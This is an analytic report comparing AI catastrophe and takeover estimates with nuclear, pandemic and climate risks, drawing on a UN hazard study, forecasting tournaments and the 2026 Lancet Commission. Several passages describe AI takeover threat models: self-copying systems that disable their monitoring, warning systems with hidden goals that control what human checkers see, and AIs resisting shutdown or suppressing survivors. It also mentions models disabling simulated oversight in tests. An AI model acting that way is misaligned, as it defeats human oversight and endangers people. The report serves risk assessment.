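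If Wan is right, a ban on AI in nuclear command would leave much of the danger in place. AI could still find targets for conventional weapons or spread false reports during a crisis, as happened when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. Governments have agreed on little even about AI in nuclear command. More than 50 states have endorsed a declaration on responsible military AI, but a state that ignores it faces no penalty.

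Garcia and the foundation describe a loss of control, but not to a system that seeks it. The foundation imagines people watching "machine-driven escalation spirals they initiated but cannot control". It also warns that authority may pass to machines without anyone choosing this, and that armies will find the shift hard to reverse once they depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, but theirs is not confined to the armed forces.

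### AI's place among 302 hazards

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) is a United Nations study of which disasters could grow into global catastrophes. It started from 302 hazards catalogued by the UN's disaster office and the International Science Council. The study surveyed specialists in all eight of the catalogue's hazard types and used 254 responses, a literature review and two expert consultations.

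Of the ten hazards that remained, four are natural or biological: volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms. Four are technological: nuclear weapons (including the nuclear winter they could cause), radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures or attacks involving internet-connected devices. The last two are international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

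In this study, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity or changes humanity's course, but leaves recovery possible. COVID-19 killed roughly 0.1% of the world's population, about a hundredth of the 10% threshold.

Stauffer and colleagues left AI out of the ten and put it in a separate category with climate change. They call both transformative processes that can "create, modify or amplify" other hazards. They also point out that AI could have worldwide effects well before it surpasses people in general ability.

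The survey gives little support for treating AI as an amplifier instead of a hazard. Respondents chose from the catalogue, which Stauffer and colleagues note doesn't seem to include AI hazards. They define a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause deaths, damage or disruption, which would easily cover AI. AI's separate category therefore reflects a gap in the catalogue more than how AI compares with pandemics or war.

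An AI takeover would also have the features that Stauffer and colleagues found in escalating hazards, which include spreading without further help, getting past established defences and changing society irreversibly. An AI system that copied itself, disabled its monitoring and kept control of critical functions would do all three. If AI can create hazards, as Stauffer and colleagues write, it can do more than amplify existing ones.

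### Several catastrophes at once

Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, tried to calculate what happens when catastrophes coincide and how many it would take to put humanity on a path to extinction. They began with five stories that run to 2075 and estimated how each would affect 19 indicators of technology, governance, the economy, society, health and the environment.

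| Scenario | What happens | Effect on world GDP in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and collapse | Fusion power brings decades of growth, which end in a disaster with a new energy technology | A steep fall from 2050, with recovery likely by 2075 |
| Climate cataclysm | Warming approaches 4 °C and a drought destroys half of food production in 2055 | A drastic fall, with recovery by 2075 |
| Runaway AI | AI allied with human elites takes over key institutions after 2050 | Very fast growth |
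| Synthetic biology in the wild | Engineered compounds escape from two laboratories and contaminate ecosystems and drinking water | Growth at or above the normal rate |
| World war | A regional war in 2055 turns nuclear and causes mass starvation | An 80% fall in 2070, with GDP barely back at its 2025 level by 2075 |

The Runaway AI scenario includes a takeover, although the AI succeeds only with human help. By 2070, after attempts to keep AI out of critical functions have failed, the governing class includes both people and machines. On its own, however, this scenario is the model's great economic success, adding trillions of dollars to the world economy. GDP measures how much a society produces, so a takeover by a productive system appears as a gain.

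Undheim and Ahmad then combined the scenarios. In one combination, AI worsens an escape of engineered organisms. In another, governments are busy with climate disasters while criminal networks and other elites help AI get into secure computer systems, and most major states collapse. A third combines economic collapse, climate change and a crisis of government. In the last, the "monster scenario", all five catastrophes occur, and people lose control of key resources because AI understands the weaknesses of their infrastructure better than any human team.

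Undheim and Ahmad's main finding is that the world recovers from any single catastrophe within 25 years, but not from several that strike close together around 2050. This result follows largely from their assumptions. In the single-catastrophe scenarios, a severe shock changes an indicator's growth rate by 50%, and usually slows growth without reversing it. In the combined scenarios, they made growth negative and allowed very little rebound before 2075. For the monster scenario, they also multiplied the downward effect by 1.1 to 1.3.

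The next table applies these rules to an imaginary economy that starts at 100 and normally grows by 3% a year. The 3% yearly decline is invented, and the last row assumes the multiplier applies to it.

| Situation | Yearly change | Economy after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | +3% | 209 |
| One severe catastrophe halves growth | +1.5% | 145 |
| A combination reverses growth | −3% | 47 |
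| All five, with a multiplier of 1.3 | −3.9% | 37 |

The switch from slower growth to decline reduces the economy from 145 to 47, and the multiplier then reduces it to 37. Undheim and Ahmad chose to make that switch, so their model can't show that combined catastrophes prevent recovery.

Undheim and Ahmad's answer to the original question also varies. They conclude that two or more catastrophes are enough, but their abstract gives three to five if the catastrophes interact modestly. The number rises to between five and seven if the damage simply adds up, yet the model has only five catastrophes to combine. They acknowledge that none of the combinations reaches extinction. Modelling a long depression is a poor substitute for modelling deaths, since humanity survived for most of its history on a tiny fraction of today's output.

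The single scenarios may be too optimistic about recovery. Undheim and Ahmad based recovery on the Great Depression, when output in the United States fell by nearly 30% and the worst effects lasted five to seven years. The Depression left farms, factories and workers in place, whereas a nuclear war would destroy many farms and factories and kill many workers. If GDP fell to a fifth of its 2025 level in 2070, it would have to grow about 38% a year to return to its 2025 level by 2075. GDP in the model has recovered by 2075 even in the climate scenario, where the story has four-fifths of humanity dead by then.

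Undheim and Ahmad admit many of these limits. They modelled the effects only through economic growth and decline, left out deaths, used few indicators, and did not trace how one catastrophe leads to the next. They also concede that some of their growth rates are unrealistic. Some inputs are now outdated. They cite the extreme emissions path RCP8.5 to support one combination, and AI becomes dangerous in their scenarios only around 2050. The stories are still useful for thinking about how a government busy with one disaster might miss another, but the calculations add little to them.

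### If AI has goals of its own

Treating AI as an amplifier has clear advantages. It requires no assumption about AI systems' goals, and armies already use some of these systems. It explains how fairly weak AI could contribute to an enormous disaster, since a small error can be enough in a tense crisis. It also takes account of how hard it would be to kill everyone. *What could go wrong?* summarises a 2025 review by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who argues that most single disasters would leave survivors somewhere. For instance, Australia might remain quite habitable after a supervolcanic eruption. He is more worried about food and power systems failing one after another.

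These advantages shrink if AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend. When AI only worsens existing dangers, reducing those dangers also reduces the harm AI can do. For example, a faulty warning system has fewer chances to do harm if rival countries make peace. Peace offers much less protection against an AI takeover. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems complete their takeover through a peace treaty.

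Safeguards against mistakes may also fail against a system that is trying to get past them. If two independent warning systems each make a certain mistake once in 1,000 cases, both will make it together only once in a million. But if both run on copies of a model with the same hidden goal, they could give the same false warning whenever it served that goal. Having an officer check the warning helps only if the system doesn't also control what the officer sees.

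Recovery from an AI takeover would also differ from recovery after a volcanic eruption, because an AI system trying to keep control might look for survivors and stop them from rebuilding. The 25-year recoveries in Undheim and Ahmad's model depend on nobody obstructing them.

Someone who sees AI as an amplifier of other risks could argue that faulty software and nervous generals exist, while a system able to take over a society does not. That is a fair reason to deal with military AI now, but a weaker reason to leave takeover out of a study that runs to 2075, because models have already disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests.

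The two views support some of the same policies. Keeping AI out of launch decisions makes sense on either view, because an AI system can't seize control without an opportunity, and an army that connects AI to its weapons provides one. The views differ more over research. Looking for hidden goals inside AI models is a priority mainly for people who think takeover is possible, and a government that relied on *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* would have little reason to fund it.

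### Counting the same event twice

If AI helps to start a nuclear war, researchers could count the deaths under AI, war or both. *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (Euronews, 2026) covers a study that lists nuclear war and malicious use of AI as separate threats to humanity. If a terrorist used AI to fake a missile attack and provoke a nuclear response, the attack would belong in both categories.

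Suppose that over a century there is a 3% chance of a nuclear war without AI involvement, a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe without nuclear war, and a 2% chance of a nuclear war that AI helps to start. If at most one of these happens, the total risk is 7%.

| Where the AI-assisted war counts | War | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under war only | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Under AI only | 3% | 4% | 7% |
| Under both | 5% | 4% | 9% |

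War is the greater threat in the first row and AI in the second, although both rows describe the same world. The last row overstates the total by two percentage points because its categories overlap. A study can still use those categories to rank threats without adding them up, as long as readers know about the overlap.

The items on the lists in this group also overlap. A single nuclear war could involve four of the ten hazards that Stauffer and colleagues chose, because it is an armed conflict that spreads radiation, damages the environment and may cause a nuclear winter. The horizon scan separately lists the declining ability to establish the truth and the collapse of truth in the age of AI, which are nearly the same issue. The number of AI issues therefore depends partly on how the organisers divided them up.

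One way around this is to ask how much preventing one cause would reduce the total risk. In the example, preventing every nuclear war would reduce it by up to five percentage points, and preventing every catastrophe that involves AI would reduce it by up to four. These figures add up to more than the total risk, but that isn't a problem, because each measures the benefit of a different policy. The true benefits might be smaller, because some wars that AI helped to start might have broken out anyway, and a society saved from one catastrophe could still suffer another.

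Classifying deaths by their immediate cause also avoids double counting, but it would attribute almost no deaths to AI. In the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills people with biological weapons, so this method would count nearly all of humanity as victims of disease.

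## The forecasting tournament that put numbers on each threat

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at a conference in Oxford about the dangers of the coming century. Respondents gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100, and the same chance that it would kill everyone. They apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest.

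Toby Ord's table in *The Precipice* covered more threats. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% from AI, 3.3% from engineered pandemics, 0.1% from nuclear war, 0.01% from natural pandemics, and one in six from all causes combined. These were one philosopher's judgments, and existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers to split the probability of an AI catastrophe among takeover, war and misuse. A single figure for AI catastrophe is therefore not the probability of a takeover.

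Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results of a later tournament with its organisers, lists several other estimates. Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk in steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build and use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways, and a 65% chance that some of these systems would seek power with serious effects, such as a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying these four probabilities gives about 14%. His estimate for a full existential catastrophe was 5%. Fodor put the risk by 2120 far lower, at 0.0005%, or one 20,000th of Ord's figure.

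### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The institute wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, and whether short-range accuracy was associated with particular views about the long run.

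Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They also wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations.

Waiting until 2100 to award prizes was impractical, so for questions about the years after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Suppose a participant believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, but expects the typical expert to say 3% and the typical superforecaster 0.5%. The participant scores well if those two predictions are close to the groups' actual forecasts, regardless of whether the 10% is accurate. The method assumes that people who understand others' judgments well also judge the risk well, which may or may not be true.

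The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, about 800 million people today, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Both definitions are based only on deaths, so neither covers a takeover that leaves people alive.

### The medians

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts' AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives the experts' nuclear figures, and the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their totals. For pathogens and natural disasters, Hadshar's comparison gives only the superforecasters' forecasts.

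| Threat | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction | Experts, catastrophe | Experts, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | – | – |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | – | – |
| Natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | – | – |
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

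Forecasters gave less thought to the pathogen figures than to the others. The institute's funders worried that a debate about engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the institute kept those questions out of the tournament and asked them once, in a survey afterwards.

Climate change has no row because the institute didn't ask how likely it was to cause a catastrophe or extinction. Participants did forecast global temperatures and the progress of clean technology, but a famine brought on by warming would count only toward the total. The superforecasters' estimates for the five causes add up to about 8%, compared with 9% for catastrophe from all causes. The institute asked about the total separately, and medians of separate questions don't have to add up, so the one-point gap doesn't measure the risk from climate change. For extinction, the five causes add up to only 0.47%,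 less than half of the total.

The tournament's forecasts therefore don't allow a comparison of AI with climate collapse, but they do allow one with nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, and AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction figure by their catastrophe figure gives roughly the probability that a catastrophe, if it happened, would lead to extinction. That probability is about 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear weapons, or 25% and 7% using the experts' figures. One possible reason for the gap is that an AI system, as noted earlier, might look for survivors.

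The two groups also differed about when AI would become dangerous. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.02% by 2030 and 1.1% by 2050, so they placed more than a third of the century's risk before 2050. Superforecasters gave 0.0001% and 0.03%, placing more than nine-tenths of the risk after 2050.

In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only once, when the second survey asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these threats. They seem to have thought AI was more neglected than nuclear risk, even though they didn't think it was more likely to cause a catastrophe.

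### What they argued about

Many of the sceptical arguments were about logistics. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact, so reducing the human population below 5,000 would require deliberately hunting people down. Another argued that an AI system would have no more reason to exterminate remote tribes than to exterminate raccoons. Others expected the world's armies to fight back while the system was still trying to control factories and mines.

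Participants who were more worried suggested that an AI system could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or attacks on supply chains. They argued that it might attack first to stop people from switching it off, or use up resources that people need to survive. It might also need only one successful attempt.

The raccoon argument is a strong argument against extinction but a weak one against takeover. An AI system that ran governments, armies and power grids could ignore the Sahara. Some teams discussed whether people would hand over critical systems. Sceptics thought people would see the danger and refuse, while others thought the gain in efficiency would be too large to resist. Nobody had to estimate the probability of such a handover, so the figures don't show which side most participants took.

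### Why the groups did not converge

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. Practical problems may partly explain this. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complex subjects. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by then. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

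A more interesting possibility is that superforecasters expected advanced AI to arrive later. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The table covers only those who answered, so its first row differs slightly from the medians above.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
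|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The experts' figure is about nine times the superforecasters' in the first row and six times in the second. If this comparison is fair, disagreement about the arrival of AGI explains only a small part of the gap. But the first question was about extinction caused by AI, while the later ones were about "human extinction" with no cause given. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1% in the tournament, so if they read the later questions literally, they thought AGI would not change the risk. They probably took the questions to be about AI.

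In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The worried group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, in which the population stayed below one million or world output below $1 trillion. The worried group also gave a 32% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within five years, compared with the sceptics' 1%, so the definition of existential catastrophe doesn't account for the gap.

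Together they looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best could be expected to close their 20-point gap by about one percentage point. To see why even a good crux closes so little of the gap, suppose the question is whether AI passes some alarming test by 2030.

| | Chance AI passes | Risk by 2100 if it passes | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't | Risk today |
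|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 80% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 0.02% | 0.12% |

A forecaster's estimate today has to be the average of the estimates they would give after each result, weighted by how likely each result is. If AI passed the test, the sceptic would raise their estimate eightfold, but the two forecasters would still be 20 points apart, compared with 16 if it failed.

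In the tournament, the most and least worried participants had agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, so events in the next few years would rarely show which side was right. The 2023 groups also disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century. Over that longer period, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI could be very dangerous but doubted that it would cause such harm this century.

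The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). Its subtitle includes the phrase "the limits of adversarial collaboration". Adversarial collaboration is research that opponents carry out together.

### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

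| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Clean technology, by contrast, fell short of the forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

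In both fields, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. People who work on a technology may tend to be optimistic about it, and the AI specialists happened to work on one that advanced quickly.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

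### Does accuracy to 2025 carry over to 2100?

The AI results give a rough measure of how much more to trust the experts than the superforecasters. The experts' probabilities for the four outcomes were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times those of the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But improvements in the same kind of model drove all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence, which favours the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four.

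Even that factor applies only to how fast AI improves. An estimate of extinction also depends on whether AI systems will have dangerous goals, whether people will give them power and whether anyone could survive an attack. A mathematics benchmark doesn't measure any of these. Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, since even the experts gave the actual results only a 25% chance on average.

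The institute checked whether participants who did well on the short-run questions held particular views about risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This undercuts both the usual argument for trusting 0.38% because of the superforecasters' record and the usual argument for trusting 3% because people who expected fast AI progress were right about it.

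Waiting won't do much to show which group was right either. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to check the forecasts, and survival would be weak evidence because both groups expected it. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, calculated in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) that someone who starts out trusting the two groups equally should raise their trust in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.7% if humanity survives to 2100.

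Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who worked on such methods, anticipated this difficulty in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, published three months before the tournament began. They wrote that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk" because feedback comes too slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

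Reciprocal scoring was meant to fill this gap, and the people who scored best gave low estimates. Among the fifth of AI experts who were best at predicting other people's answers, the median for extinction from AI was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Among the best superforecasters it was 0.088%. The first group had only five people, so its median is weak evidence for the sceptics. Superforecasters also owed their higher scores to predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar points out that they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Familiarity with one another's views may have raised their scores without making them better judges of extinction risk.

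### Who the experts were

About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members have long treated AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, so a different set of AI specialists might well have given a lower median. The high dropout rate could also have raised the median if the experts who stayed took such risks more seriously than those who left.

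Self-selection among the experts doesn't prove they were wrong. People who become convinced that AI is dangerous often go to work on the problem, and may learn more about it by doing so. Superforecasters were also a selected group, chosen for their success on questions about politics and economics that mostly resolve within a couple of years. Forecasters often do best on such questions by assuming that little will change, and that habit may mislead them about a technology that is changing quickly.

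The gap between the groups seems to have been partly a general difference in outlook. The institute emphasises that, in percentage points, they were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. As ratios, the gaps were almost the same. The experts' figure was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for extinction from AI and 7.4 times for extinction from nuclear war, a subject on which effective altruists usually give low estimates. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease.

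Experts and superforecasters differed on nuclear risk partly because forecasters disagreed about nuclear winter, as climate modellers do. *Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*, a later study with 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, again found the experts more pessimistic, this time about a nuclear catastrophe by 2045.

How a question is asked can affect the answer more than who answers it. When the institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million when people answered in odds instead of percentages and saw different examples. An employee of the institute thought this kind of effect had probably influenced tournament participants less than the public. That is plausible, but it's unclear how much less. The tournament's own briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. If that list influenced the AI experts,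 their 3% isn't a fully independent check on the earlier figures.

### Newer forecasts

In November 2025, the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. They answer new questions roughly once a month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, as it reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years.

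The table compares the panel's forecasts with those of the 2022 experts. Its last row comes from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), in which the institute took the median forecast of four leading AI models.

| Who made the forecast | AI catastrophe by 2050 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | 5% | 12% | 20% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
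| Expert panel, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 6% | 12.3% | 19% |

Experts look less worried in 2026 than in 2022, even though AI improved faster in those four years than almost anyone had expected. It is more likely that the institute asked different people than that the progress reassured them. The broader panel probably includes a smaller share of people who came to AI because they feared it. The drop is some of the best evidence that selection raised the 2022 medians, although the newer question covers catastrophes that AI causes directly, which may exclude some that the earlier forecasters had in mind.

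The panel's answers depend heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2%. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, it is 10%. The median expert attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. Some experts who gave AI a large share argued that it would soon be involved in every kind of catastrophe, so their answers may include wars that other forecasters would count separately.

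Superforecasters now expect faster AI progress than they did before. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute reports that in April and May 2026 both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. This definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than the one from 2022. Even so, superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than experts do. Over nine months, they also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did.

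Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had done better but had still underestimated it. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

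If late dates for AGI had been the main reason for the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction, those estimates should now be rising. The institute's summary doesn't show whether they are, because it gives the panel's catastrophe medians for experts only. Superforecasters put the chance of a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, at 70%, and experts put it at 62%. The panel answered before the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

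The AI models' forecasts are close to those of the worried experts of 2022. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test, ForecastBench. But in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander writes that the systems that do this well are usually specialised, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. He adds that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less conventional questions. The institute's four models were presumably also trained on the tournament's published results and years of argument about them, which may partly explain the agreement. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, which includes the human experts' 2%.

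The institute also asks the models for the probability of "AI-enabled human disempowerment", which is much closer to a takeover than either outcome in the 2022 tournament.

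## The Lancet Commission on threats to health this century

Four years after the tournament, a group of health experts used its forecasts of extinction from AI in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented its report in Berlin on 11 October 2026. The report compares 17 threats over the period from 2025 to 2100, including AI, smoking and air pollution.

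Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, chairs the Commission with Christopher Murray. Murray directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which runs the Global Burden of Disease study, a continuing estimate of the causes of illness and death in 204 countries.

IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) lists pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, excess weight and antimicrobial resistance as subjects for the new Commission, and allows for others. It doesn't name AI or nuclear war. In an IHME podcast (2026), Murray recalls that policymakers laughed when the commissioners raised AI three years earlier.

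### The gap between two futures

For each threat, the Commission compares the best and worst futures it considers plausible and measures the difference in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). It calls this the "amenable burden", the health loss that policy could still prevent. Murray says the Commission avoided a single forecast because governments might react to it and make it wrong. Designers of emissions pathways face the same difficulty.

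The two futures are based on what countries have experienced over about the past 35 years. No country has reduced obesity, for instance, but some have kept the increase small while in others it has soared. The Commission asks how much disease there would be if the whole world followed the best or the worst of these records.

Small differences in the yearly change in a disease's burden add up over 75 years. Suppose a disease causes the loss of 10 million healthy years of life annually. If the burden shrinks by 1% a year, as in the most successful country, the total by 2100 is about 524 million. If it grows by 1% a year, as in the least successful one, the total is about 1,120 million. The difference, nearly 600 million DALYs, is the amenable burden, compared with roughly 500 million DALYs lost to COVID-19.

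A threat scores highly on this measure if it affects many people and countries have handled it very differently. Using past records avoids wild guesses, but it assumes that the next 75 years will bring nothing much better or worse than the last 35. New weight-loss drugs may already make that assumption too pessimistic for obesity. In a June 2026 interview, Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease*, Murray says he is "pretty hopeful" that the drugs will slow the increase in obesity. If no country has gone through a particular disaster, there is no best or worst record to use.

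### The pyramid

The Commission arranges the threats in a three-level pyramid, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*.

| Level | Threats |
|---|---|
| Could cause human extinction by 2100 | Malicious AI; nuclear war followed by famine |
| Major catastrophic threats, over a billion DALYs each | Air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, collapse of international health aid, conventional armed conflict, high alcohol use, high blood pressure, income inequality, low educational attainment, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking, unhealthy ageing |
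| Wider landscape | Other diseases and risks to health |

The Commission ranks AI and nuclear war highest because of how bad they could be, although it considers both unlikely. Among the other 15 threats, obesity has the largest amenable burden. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, puts it at 23.1 billion DALYs, equivalent to about 46 COVID-19 pandemics. Low educational attainment follows with 16.1 billion, more than two-thirds of it in sub-Saharan Africa. It counts as a health threat because educated adults live longer and the children of educated mothers are more likely to survive. The Commission's baseline forecast for all illness and injury from 2025 to 2100 is 246 billion DALYs.

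Accounts of the billion-DALY threshold differ. Kanem said at the launch that each of the 15 would cause a billion DALYs in the baseline forecast, while Dockrill writes of a billion that people could avoid. A disease that causes 5 billion DALYs in every plausible future would count under Kanem's definition but not Dockrill's.

The burdens can't be added together, because the Commission calculated each one separately. A man who dies of a heart attack may have smoked and had high blood pressure, and his death would count towards both. The ranking also depends on how the Commission defined its categories. The obesity entry includes poor diet and lack of exercise, and it would be smaller if those had their own entries.

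IHME stresses that the list is not a policy ranking, which seems right because the size of a burden doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce.

### What "malicious AI" covers

Most coverage of the AI entry has been about biological weapons. A natural disease that kills too quickly tends to die out because its victims have little time to infect others. Murray points out that this doesn't protect against a designed disease, since a terrorist doesn't care whether the germ survives its first outbreak.

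In *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, the science writer Cribb (2026) lists the routes to AI disaster that the Commission considered. People could use AI to bring down governments or destroy financial systems. Falsehoods that AI produces by mistake could spread through medicine, politics and food supply. The last route is loss of control to "unaligned" artificial general intelligence, whose intermediate goals lead to "human disempowerment or elimination". The Commission considers this a particular danger if AI agents gain access on their own to financial networks, key infrastructure or physical tools. This last route is an AI takeover, and it could happen without anyone intending harm.

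The label "malicious AI" therefore doesn't fit. IHME's phrase "malicious use of AI" implies a person with bad intentions, though the label could perhaps mean that the AI itself is malicious. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's owners want it to follow their rules, and the system is indifferent to people rather than hostile. Unintentional mistakes by AI don't fit the label either.

A misleading label could lead governments to choose the wrong remedies. Murray mentions controls on who can buy the ingredients for making DNA as a defence against biological weapons, and he suggests making hospitals more resilient in case critical systems are manipulated. He finds alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, the really hard part, because the companies argue that competition with China prevents anyone from slowing down. A health minister who knew only the label might fund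 the DNA controls and assume that they dealt with the AI threat. Press coverage encourages this misunderstanding. The news site bdnews24.com, in *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026), describes the danger as the "weaponisation" of AI and doesn't mention loss of control.

The label also doesn't match the odds given with it. The Commission's report puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. These figures come from the tournament, where much of the argument was about AI systems that attack people on their own initiative. The same superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, about a fortieth of their figure for AI. Unless they counted AI-designed diseases only under AI, they can't have thought that terrorists using such diseases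 were the main route to extinction from AI. This isn't conclusive, because they gave the pathogen question less thought, but most of the 0.4% probably reflects scenarios closer to a takeover.

### Climate change and conventional war

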